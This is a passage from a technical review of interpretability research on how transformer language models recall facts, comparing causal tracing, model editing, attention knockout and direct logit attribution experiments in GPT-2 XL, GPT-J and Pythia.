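x(L) = x_clean(ℓ) + Σ a(k) + Σ m*(k),

where both sums run over the layers k after ℓ up to L, a(k) is the attention output and m*(k) the corrupted MLP output. In an ordinary restored run, the MLP outputs would depend on the clean state. The gap between the two effects is therefore the part that passes through later MLP layers at this token.

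Meng and colleagues also ran the opposite version, in which they froze the attention outputs at the subject token and left the MLP layers free. Only the heads that write to the subject's position are frozen here. The heads at the final position, which read the subject on either route, can still attend to it. The possible outcomes for a state restored in an early layer have different implications:

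| Frozen at the last subject token | Effect of restoring an early state | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Later MLP outputs | Disappears | MLP layers have to process the state before other positions can use it, as on the enriched-subject route |
| Later MLP outputs | Remains | Later heads can use the barely processed name, as on the direct token route |
| Later attention outputs | Disappears | This position still has to collect information from the rest of the name |
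| Later attention outputs | Remains | The state already contains enough of the name |

For a state restored in a late layer, a surviving effect has another explanation: the MLP layers may already have done their part.

In GPT-2 XL, freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but made little difference in higher layers. Meng and colleagues place the change at roughly layer 18. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. In the hypothetical example, restoring the state at "le" after layer 3 might raise the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.300, but only to 0.010 with the later MLP outputs frozen. About 97% of the effect would then depend on those MLP layers.

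*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, describes the experiment on GPT-J. Attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect, probably because the model was assembling the pieces of the name. But the severing test suggested that attention at this token was not important for recalling the fact.

These results are the paper's best evidence against the direct token route. An early state contains the clean embedding of the last name token, and the frozen MLP outputs can't change in response to it. If late heads usually read the answer directly off that token, restoring it should have helped even with the MLP outputs frozen, but on average it didn't.

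The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the frozen MLP outputs were computed from a noisy name. They may point to another subject or, after layer normalization, leave the clean embedding with little influence. A head that reads the raw token in the clean run could therefore fail to do so here. States restored at higher layers still have an effect despite the corrupted outputs that come after them, which is some evidence against this problem. But a state restored at layer 3 has many more corrupted outputs added to it than one restored at layer 25. Replacing the MLP outputs with their average over many prompts would be a less disruptive test.

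Another limitation is that causal tracing restores only one token to its clean value. On the direct token route, the clue may be in an earlier token, as it seems to be in "Mitsubishi Electric", and that token stays noisy. Restoring a state at "Electric" therefore gives little evidence about whether later heads can read "Mitsubishi".

Severing could also break the direct token route if the attention heads on that route depend on the first MLP layer having processed the tokens. This could explain a loss of effect in the first few layers, but it would not easily explain a loss that continues into the middle of the network.

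Freezing the MLP outputs would remove a guess based on the name as well as a stored fact. So even if MLP processing is essential, the result shows only the route through the model and can't distinguish between the two.

### Noise or another subject

All these results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues tried two other noise distributions and added noise to the token after the subject. The early site remained, but the effects were smaller. Noise of only one standard deviation hardly reduced the answer's probability, so there was too little to restore. However, every version used random noise, which produces vectors that don't occur in training.

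Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject. They collected 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and the same prompt about Don Shula (football). In GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak no longer stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

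The two methods remove different information. After a swap from Wagner to Shula, the model still has the name of a sportsman, so restoring a state recovers only what distinguishes the two men. Noise can hide even the fact that the subject is a person. Restoring a state that conveys only "an athlete" could then raise the probability of "baseball" along with every other sport. This would inflate the peak even if the model recalled nothing about Wagner himself.

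Noise may also disrupt the parts of the model that would normally use the restored information. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the missing name, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they gave the two names 26% and 21%. After a swap, restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the normal preference for the right name. Under noise, the same step recovered only about half of it.

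They don't conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. In GPT-J, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave sharper peaks than noise did. The evidence is also mixed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a task unrelated to factual recall. Noise produced repeated characters, code fragments and other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, but the main findings held when the researchers used neutral words instead.

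Swapping names also lets the researcher choose what stays the same. Replacing Thomas Ong with Tommy Nilsson changes both the person and the nationality the name suggests, while replacing him with another Ong with a different citizenship changes the person but keeps most of that suggestion. If a restored state still brings back "Singapore" after the second swap, the surname alone cannot explain it. Adding noise doesn't allow this comparison because it damages everything about the name at once.

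### Probability or logit difference, one layer or several

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the answer to the swapped prompt. This difference doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all sports equally, and it makes components that make the correct answer less likely easier to detect. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that send each token to selected groups of weights.

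The choice affects how important the last subject token appears. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By logit difference, the last token is only slightly ahead after a swap, and under noise the middle tokens matter more.

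Measuring effects in probability exaggerates the lead of whichever activation has the largest effect. Suppose the model considers only two answers, and the correct one leads by 7 logits in the clean run and trails by 7 after the swap. (The average lead in GPT-2 XL was 6.85.) Restoring one activation raises the difference by 3.5 logits, a quarter of the way back to the clean value, and restoring another raises it by 7, half of the way. The second effect is twice as large in logits, but the first activation raises the correct answer's probability from 0.1% to only 2.9%, while the second raises it to 50%.

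Restoring neighbouring layers together in a window also raises the peak. Using the original noise and probability measure, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP layers one at a time and added up the effects of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers. Restoring the same layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers may jointly make a change that none can make alone. In either case, a peak for a ten-layer window measures the effect of restoring all ten layers together.

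MLP layers that build up facts gradually would fit this pattern, so it isn't evidence against the enriched-subject route. But it makes the middle layers look more special than they are individually. The severing experiment also corrupted the subject with noise and measured the effect in probability. The size of the effect could change if the experiment swapped in another subject and measured logit differences instead.

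### Does it matter that facts can be edited elsewhere?

Meng and colleagues also used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which inserts a new fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. They chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effects, and took the success of the edits as further evidence that middle MLP layers store facts.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where such edits work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME at nine different layers to insert a false answer. For each fact and layer, they compared the rise in the false answer's probability with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing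 effect increased this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME worked at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when they trained the model to give the correct answer to a noisy subject, the task most like causal tracing.

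The usual reply, which Hase and colleagues also make, is that causal tracing tests where activations carry information about the answer as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires finding the weights that can most effectively change that answer. Many layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit in one may override what others have written. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and point out that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

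*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a mechanism that would explain the mismatch. An MLP layer can contain a direction that hardly varies between the relevant prompts but would change the output if something activated it. A rank-one edit can connect the subject to this dormant direction and so produce the new answer, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

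More recent results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak relationship in more models, while *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and words with higher tracing effects. Some researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026), which found that instruction tuning moved the peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

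The objection weakens causal tracing less than it weakens the use of edits as confirmation. A successful edit at the last subject token shows that later layers can use a fact an MLP layer writes there, but the unedited model might still take its answer from the name tokens.

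## What happens when the final position cannot attend to the subject?

Information about the subject can reach the final position only through attention, so blocking attention in selected layers shows when it arrives. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and called it attention knockout. They then examined what the subject's vector contains at that stage, and whether later heads can still produce the answer from an earlier version of the vector. That last experiment is the closest they come to comparing the two routes directly.

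### Blocking a connection

Every attention head in a GPT model has a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. The head adds the mask's entries to its attention scores before the softmax:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + M(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k) + M(i, k)).

The entry M(i, j) is −∞ if position j comes after i, and 0 otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is zero, an entry of −∞ makes the attention weight zero. To knock out the connection from the final position to "Ong", the researcher sets the entry for those two positions to −∞ for every head in the layer. The final position can still attend to the rest of the prompt, and other positions can still attend to "Ong".

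If you block only one layer, its neighbours may carry the same information, so Geva and colleagues blocked a window of layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and moved it through the network. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as a 60% drop.

Knockout also increases the head's attention to the other tokens, because its weights still have to add up to one. If the head would have given a share B of its attention to the blocked positions, the softmax divides each remaining weight by 1 − B. In the "Sven Ong" example, the name received 0.9 of the attention, so blocking it would raise the other tokens' share from 0.1 to 1, a tenfold increase. Some of the damage may therefore come from the larger contribution of the other tokens rather than the loss of the subject's information.

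Unlike causal tracing, knockout leaves the input clean and tests whether the model's output depends on a particular connection. If later heads could produce "Singapore" from the vector at either "Thomas" or "Ong", blocking one alone might change little. Heimersheim and Nanda advise replacing activations rather than removing them in most situations. With this change to knockout, the heads would still read a name, but from a prompt about Tommy Nilsson.

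### When the subject's information arrives

Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completes correctly. A prediction counted as correct if it was the first token of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Meng and colleagues had built CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, for their editing experiments.

In both models, blocking the final position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the tokens outside the subject reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) repeated the experiment in several multilingual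 models and also found that the subject's information mattered most in later layers.

The 60% fall overstates the importance of the subject, because many prompts begin with the subject, and blocking it then blocks the first position as well. *Recall and regurgitation in GPT2* reports that after about layer 8, most attention in GPT-2 XL goes to the first token. When Geva and colleagues blocked the first position, the answer's probability usually fell substantially, whichever token was there. When they left it open, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40%.

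That lower figure may understate the subject's importance, because the test behind it leaves part of the name visible in prompts that begin with the name. But the peak stayed in the same layers, and it also appeared there when the relation came before the subject. Changing the window size did not change the overall pattern either, except that blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, probably because several layers carry that information.

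Within the subject, the last token mattered most. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position's attention to all but one subject token in GPT-2 XL. The prediction was usually unaffected if the remaining token was the last one, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was the first or second-to-last.

Knockout shows when information moves from the subject to the final position, and a late transfer is compatible with both the enriched-subject route and the direct token route. The name's tokens are in the residual stream from the start, so heads that needed only those tokens could read them in the first few layers. But heads on the direct token route may also have to act late, because until the final position has received information about the relation, nothing there indicates whether "Ong" should lead to a country or a language. GPT-2's late copying of "plasma" also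 shows that a model can preserve a token through most of its layers before using it. The contents of the subject's vector therefore matter more than the timing of the transfer.

### What the subject's vector contains

Geva and colleagues tracked the vector's content from layer to layer using what they call the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They used the same measure for the name's embeddings. For each subject, they retrieved 100 paragraphs and kept those that contained its exact name, an average of 58 for GPT-2 XL and 54 for GPT-J.

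In the middle and upper layers, the rate climbs towards 50% at the last subject token but is much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final position. For example, at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the name of the ice hockey player Mark Messier include "Jr", "Sr" and "Clarence", which would suit almost any man. By layer 35, they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

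To find the source of these words, Geva and colleagues set the output of either the attention part or the MLP part of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and let the rest of the model run normally. They then measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP outputs reduced it by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The 88% must be a relative fall because the rate never exceeds 50%. A rate of 50% would drop to 6%, not far above the 2% or so expected from random tokens. GPT-J showed a similar pattern at layer 22.

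The result is strong evidence that early MLP layers are needed to build the enriched vector. It is weaker evidence that the model answers from that vector, because the experiment measured the attributes rate rather than the probability of the answer. An attention head might still map the token "Ong" to "Singapore" even when the logit lens shows nothing relevant at that position. Also, the first MLP layer affects almost everything GPT-2 does, so removing a window that includes it may ruin the vector for reasons unrelated to facts.

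A high attributes rate doesn't prove that the model knows the individual either. Words such as "Tokyo" and "Japanese" occur in many paragraphs about people with Japanese names, so they would count as attributes even if an MLP layer had guessed them from the name. Geva and colleagues examined the parts of the MLP outputs that contributed most in the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. For the spiritual teacher Bhaktisiddhanta Saraswati, layer 5 promoted "India", "Hindu" and "guru", words that could be guessed from the name. For the footballer Mark Walters, layer 10 promoted "midfielder" and "striker", which his name doesn't suggest. But the same update promoted "touchdowns" and "rebounds", so it seems to represent sport in general more than his career. Geva and colleagues chose these examples by hand and didn't measure how common such cases are.

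The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could reflect information that was present all along but became readable only later. Geva and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and continues to rise in the last few layers, where the method works better.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the overall rise, but it doesn't establish when the model retrieves a fact. Early MLP layers might write "hockey" in a form that the logit lens can't decode, or they might only identify Mark Messier, with later layers supplying his sport. Both accounts are versions of the enriched-subject route and fit the finding that removing early MLP layers empties the list at layer 40.

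### Extraction events

An extraction event occurs when an attention layer's output at the final position has the model's answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 68.2% of prompts, in 2.15 layers per prompt on average. The events were concentrated in the upper layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most. MLP outputs at the final position had the answer as their top token for 31.3% of prompts, sometimes after an attention layer had already produced it.

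Geva and colleagues tested whether attention simply copies an answer that is already prominent in the subject's vector. For each extraction event, they used the logit lens to find the answer's rank at the last subject token. Its average rank there was 999.5, whereas in the attention output it ranked first, by the definition of an extraction event. They conclude that attention contributes substantially to selecting the answer from many candidates.

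A direct token route would produce the same contrast. If a head maps "Ong" to "Singapore", "Singapore" needn't rank highly at the position of "Ong". The low rank shows that the heads transform what they read, but it doesn't show whether they read a fact or a token. The average rank can also be misleading, because a few answers near the bottom of the 50,257-token vocabulary would make it much worse.

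### How much do the earlier name tokens contribute?

Geva and colleagues also measured extraction while blocking the final position's attention to different sets of tokens. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one extraction event in an attention layer.

| The final position cannot attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing blocked) | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
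| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All tokens outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the last subject token | 23.5% | 31.3% |

GPT-2 XL loses 30.5 percentage points when the last subject token is blocked, and another 7.5 when the earlier ones are blocked as well. GPT-J loses 35.6 and then another 13.3. Heads can evidently get useful information from the earlier tokens when the last one is unavailable. The direct token route offers a simple explanation, because a token such as "Hiro" may suggest the answer wherever it appears in the name.

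However, the vectors at earlier tokens pass through MLP layers too. In "Windows Media Player", the vector at "Windows" may already contain facts about Microsoft's operating system, so a head that reads it would be using an enriched vector from an earlier position. This would fit the causal traces in which the decisive states were at "Windows" and "Mitsubishi". Some of the loss may also come from the first-position effect. If a prompt begins with a name of several tokens, blocking the whole name also blocks the first position, while blocking only the name's last token does not.

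The gap is also weak evidence of what the model does under normal conditions. GPT-2 XL usually made the same prediction when only the last subject token was visible, so the earlier tokens were rarely essential. They may serve mainly as a substitute when the last token is blocked. Measuring their normal contribution to extraction would require blocking only the earlier tokens, and the table does not include that condition.

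Geva and colleagues argue that the critical information is concentrated at the last subject token and the final position, because extraction recovers to 44.4% when the final position can attend only to these two. The GPT-J figures support this less well, because the same condition gives 34.8%, lower than the 41.1% that remains when only the last subject token is blocked. Restricting attention to the two positions usually also blocks attention to the first position, and the resulting disruption might explain the low figure.

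In the last row of the table, the final position can attend only to the last subject token. Each head's attention weight there must therefore be 1, whatever the final position contains, so the attention output depends only on the vector at that token. If the subject comes before the relation, that vector contains no information about the relation, because no position can attend to later ones. Yet the answer was the top token in at least one layer for 23.5% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 31.3% in GPT-J.

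In at least some of these cases, the model may have produced the attribute it associates most strongly with the subject, without using the relation to select it. This attribute could be a famous fact, such as Apple for the iPod, or a country that the name suggests. Prompts that end with the subject need a different explanation, because the subject's vector can then contain information about the relation.

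### Why does some extraction survive?

When the final position cannot attend to any of the subject's tokens, extraction events still occur for 30.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Some of these answers may come from prompt bias, as when the model predicts "Canada" for an invented name. In other cases, a pair of heads may have carried information about the subject to the final position through another token, such as "citizen". Knocking out the direct connection doesn't prevent this.

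Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockout doesn't account for information that leaks around the block. For example, information may pass between the two positions in earlier layers. They say that blocking a range of layers reduces this problem. Their main goal was to find critical connections, and they argue that a connection is critical if removing it damages the prediction, even if other information leaks around it.

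This answers the objection for the 60% fall but not for the 30.2%, because blocking a wider range of layers still leaves the detour through "citizen" open. The paper also doesn't state which layers the researchers blocked for the extraction table. Some of the 30.2% may therefore still depend on the subject, so the figure is an upper limit on how often attention can produce the answer without the subject under these conditions.

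*Back to the Question* (2026) uses a stricter design for models that answer questions about images. To keep irrelevant images from influencing the answer, it blocks attention to them from every position after the last image, including the question and the formatting instructions, within a band of layers. The equivalent for a factual prompt would be to block attention to the name from "is", "a", "citizen" and "of" together, starting in the first layer. If extraction still occurred, prompt bias would be the most likely explanation.

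Attention knockout could also test whether the model combines the parts of a name. Blocking "Ong" from attending to "Thomas" in the early layers would prevent the last subject token, "Ong", from receiving the first name, without changing the token's own embedding. A fact about this particular man should then become harder to retrieve, but an association between "Ong" and "Singapore" should remain. Geva and colleagues blocked only connections to the final position, so they didn't run this test.

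### Giving later heads an earlier version of the name

The experiment most relevant to the two routes changes what the attention heads receive instead of blocking attention. Geva and colleagues stored the vectors at the subject's positions after an early layer, then supplied them to all the attention layers that follow. With vectors from layer 1, a head in layer 30 receives the name as it was after one layer of processing. They tested vectors from layers 0 (the raw embeddings), 1, 5, 10 and 20. For comparison, they did the same with the vectors at the final position and at the other positions outside the subject.

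Blocking this attention should prevent extraction on the enriched-subject route but leave it largely intact on the direct token route. In GPT-2 XL, using early subject vectors reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early vectors at the other positions had a weaker effect, which Geva and colleagues take to mean that those positions are ready for use very early. Results for GPT-J were similar.

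A separate, gradient-based estimate of each position's influence supports this result. The subject's positions remained relevant to the answer through about the first two-thirds of the network, while the relation's words mattered mostly in the first few layers.

When the researchers supplied raw embeddings (layer-0 vectors) at positions outside the subject, the extraction rate was only 5%, compared with 59% for layer-1 vectors. Those positions hold words such as "is" and "citizen", which don't require the model to look up a person. Later heads evidently cannot use embeddings that no layer has processed, whatever the word. A failure with the subject's raw embeddings is therefore not evidence of a lookup, and the informative comparisons begin at layer 1. The 50% figure probably describes those comparisons, because otherwise the effect at the other positions would not have been weaker.

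It is unclear from the paper whether the 50% fall is relative or in percentage points. From the normal rate of 68.2%, a relative fall would leave 34.1%, and a fall of 50 points would leave 18.2%. The relative reading is more likely, because the paper's 60% fall in probability and 88% fall in the attributes rate are also relative.

On that reading, extraction survives for at least a third of all prompts. This supports the direct token route less than it seems to, because 30.2% of prompts had an extraction event even when the final position could not attend to the subject. The early vectors may therefore have added only about four percentage points to the extraction rate, whereas normal attention adds 38 points over a complete block. If the fall was 50 points instead, extraction was less common with the early vectors than with attention to the subject blocked, so the vectors must have interfered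 with extraction in some other way.

This comparison suggests that the direct token route explains few of the extraction events in this sample, but the estimate is rough. The two experiments may have covered different layers, and neither rate shows which prompts were affected. Leakage could also make 30.2% too high a baseline. Under knockout, "citizen" can still collect processed information about Ong and pass it to the final position. Supplying early vectors to every position's attention would prevent "citizen" from collecting that information.

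The surviving extraction could also come from very early lookups. A layer-1 vector at "Ong" includes the output of one attention layer and one MLP layer, and a layer-5 vector includes the output of several of each. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that early layers partly specialise in processing recent tokens, which could include combining the pieces of a name. For a well-known subject, the first few MLP layers might be enough to retrieve the attribute. This would still count as the enriched-subject route, even though the middle layers play no part.

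The experiment may also err in the opposite direction, by breaking a direct token route that the model normally uses. The subject's vector affects both how much a head attends to it and what the head writes, so replacing the vector changes both. A head in layer 30 might map an early vector at "Ong" to "Singapore" if it attended to it, but fail to attend because earlier layers have not yet marked the vector as the end of a person's name.

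One way to separate these effects would be to keep the attention weights from the normal run and replace only the vectors that the heads transmit. If extraction still failed, a lack of attention could not be the reason, and the heads would need something that the layers after the first few had added to the name.

### The restriction to correct answers

All these experiments used prompts that the models complete correctly. Geva and colleagues say in the notes to their code that they chose such prompts to ensure that each prediction involves extracting an attribute. This makes sense for studying how an answer reaches the output, but an attention output can contain either a recalled fact or a correct guess.

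The averages may therefore combine facts about individuals with associations based on names and relations. If the extraction rate falls by half, every kind of answer could have become somewhat harder to extract, or recalled facts could have disappeared while guesses from the name survived. To tell which happened, researchers would need to see the prompts for which extraction still succeeds and compare the results with those for invented names, where the model has no individual to look up. Saynova and colleagues later applied attention knockout separately to guesses based on names.

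## What does direct logit attribution show, and what does it leave undecided?

Attention knockout shows that the final position needs information from the subject, but it doesn't show which heads deliver the answer or how much each adds to the answer's score. Direct logit attribution calculates these amounts from one run of the model, without changing any activations. It covers only what each component writes to the final position, so it doesn't show how earlier layers processed the name.

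### Splitting the answer's score

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at the final position after the last layer is a sum:

r = e + Σ a(h) + Σ m(ℓ).

Here e is the embedding of the prompt's last token, a(h) the output of attention head h, and m(ℓ) the output of MLP layer ℓ. If the unembedding acted on r directly, the logit of answer o would be the dot product u(o) · r, where u(o) is the answer's row of the unembedding matrix. This product is a sum with one term per component.

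Layer normalization complicates this. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts each number by learned constants. Researchers can absorb everything except the division into u(o) and an offset b(o) that is the same for every prompt. That leaves

logit(o) = b(o) + (1/σ) · u(o) · r,

and the contribution of a component with output c is

DLA(c) = (1/σ) · u(o) · c.

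The value of σ depends on all the components together, and the method keeps it fixed at its value in the run. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit, apart from the offset. But a contribution is not the amount by which the logit would fall without the component, because removing c changes σ and so rescales everything else. If σ′ is the standard deviation after the removal, the fall differs from DLA(c) by

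u(o) · (r − c) · (1/σ − 1/σ′).

Suppose a head contributes 0.2 to the answer's logit and the rest of the model contributes 10. If removing the head lowers σ by 1%, the rest of the model's contribution rises to about 10.1. The logit therefore falls by about 0.1, from 10.2 to 10.1, which is half the head's attributed contribution.

Errors of this size are common. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. It was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. Estimates of small contributions are therefore rough. Comparing two answers helps, because the rescaling then acts on the difference between their logits, which is usually much smaller than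 the logits themselves.

### Splitting a head by source token

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) took the method a step further in *Summing Up The Facts*. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits by position too. The part that comes from token j is

(1/σ) · A(i, j) · u(o) · W x(j),

where A(i, j) is the attention weight from the final position i, W the head's OV circuit and x(j) the normalized vector at token j. Adding these parts over the subject's tokens, and separately over the relation's tokens, shows where a head got what it wrote.

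In a hypothetical example, two heads attend from the end of "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", with σ = 2. Head 1 has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Ong" and 0.2 on "citizen". Head 2 has 0.1 on "Ong" and 0.9 on "citizen". Each cell is the attention weight times a made-up value of u(o) · W x(j), divided by σ.

| | Singapore | Mandarin | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, from "Ong" | 0.8 × 5 / 2 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 6 / 2 = 2.4 | 0 |
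| Head 1, from "citizen" | 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1 |
| Head 2, from "Ong" | 0.1 × 2 / 2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2, from "citizen" | 0.9 × 4 / 2 = 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 / 2 = 2.25 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.35 |

Head 1 scores Mandarin highest and head 2 scores Sweden highest, but together they make Singapore about five times as likely as either of those words. Head 1 gives high scores to words associated with Ong, head 2 gives high scores to countries, and only Singapore gets a high score from both.

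### Three kinds of head in Pythia-2.8B

Chughtai and colleagues looked for this pattern in Pythia-2.8B, a model released in 2023. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, such as "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", covering ten relations. They kept a prompt if the correct answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first. The first token of each answer had to identify it, so most of the answers are names of sports, countries, cities and the like.

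They also tried to avoid attributes that the model could read off the name's tokens, such as the sex of someone called Michael. This suits a study of stored facts, but it means the results can't show how often the model uses the direct token route.

For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues averaged a head's contribution to the correct answer over all the prompts. They called the head a subject head if the part from the subject's tokens was more than ten times the part from the relation's tokens, a relation head if the relation's part was more than ten times the subject's, and mixed otherwise. In the example above, head 1 would be a subject head (2.0 against 0.1) and head 2 a relation head (1.8 against 0.1). They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Among the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed.

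Relation heads raise the logits for many answers of the right kind, whatever the subject is. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest one raised the logits for England and the Netherlands more than for France. To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from a prompt about another subject. For sports this made no difference on average, and for countries it slightly weakened the preference for the right answer.

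Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one such head in layer 22 added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's tokens. The relation's tokens added slightly more to "games" (1.08), but the head's total was higher for "basketball" (1.43, against 1.35 for "games").

The MLP layers at the final position act much like relation heads. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output raised the logits for Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia the most, and France was not among its top 50 tokens.

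The split shows which position a head read from, but the information may have originated elsewhere. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head raised the logit for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Earlier heads had evidently copied facts about the athlete to the positions of words such as "sport".

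The same thing happens to some extent in the smaller model. In 11 of 18 cases, blocking this transfer lowered the correct answer's rank in the part of the mixed heads' output that came from the relation's tokens. The average fall was 167 places, but nearly all of that came from a single case, and the median was 2. A relation's contribution can therefore include some information about the subject.

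### Why "basketball" rises when the question is about a country

On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still raise the logit for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues say these heads "misfire". Because the name comes before the relation, the relation can affect what a subject head takes from the vector at "Jordan" only by changing how much the head attends to that position. One head in layer 22 attended strongly to "Jordan" whichever relation followed, so it raised that logit every time.

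Some heads are more selective. One in layer 17 attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city, but the researchers found only a handful of such cases. In Pythia-2.8B, attention often extracts several attributes of the subject, and other components raise the logits of answers in the right category. This qualifies the account by Geva and colleagues, in which late attention extracts the attribute that fits the relation. The model's final ranking for the Eiffel Tower's country has traces of both effects, with France first, followed by Belgium (another country) and then Paris (another attribute of the tower).

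Misfiring is consistent with both the direct token route and the enriched-subject route, since a head that links the token "Jordan" to basketball would also do so regardless of the question. A further calculation by Chughtai and colleagues gives some hints about what the heads read. They took the vector at the last subject token and calculated what various subject heads would write if they attended only to it. One head produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer.

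For Michael Jordan, one country head produced "USA", while another produced "Jordan" and "Nile". The second head seems to have processed the surname as a country name, or just copied it. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a third head ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish". This looks more like an association with a Scandinavian name than a fact about him, although his Nobel Prize, which is awarded in Sweden, might also explain it. These are individual examples, but they suggest that one vector can hold both facts about a person and associations with the name, and that different heads extract different parts of it.

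### Is the answer a sum of insufficient parts?

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that factual recall is additive, meaning that several components independently raise the score of the correct answer. Their effects on other words differ, so the correct answer ends up with the highest total. They compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit gives a point if the number is divisible by 2, another gives a point if it is divisible by 3, and the number passes if it has more than 1.5 points, so it needs both.

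This sum adds scores for the subject and the relation, unlike the sums that fail for crossed names and sports. An MLP layer may already have combined the two parts of the name before any head reads the subject.

The researchers attributed 18% of the answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers, after leaving out several components that lower the logit. They then removed each group's direct contribution to the logits but left its effect on later layers in place, because those layers can make up for a missing component (self-repair). For four of the relations, the table shows how much each removal raised the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability.

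| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays in the league called the | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

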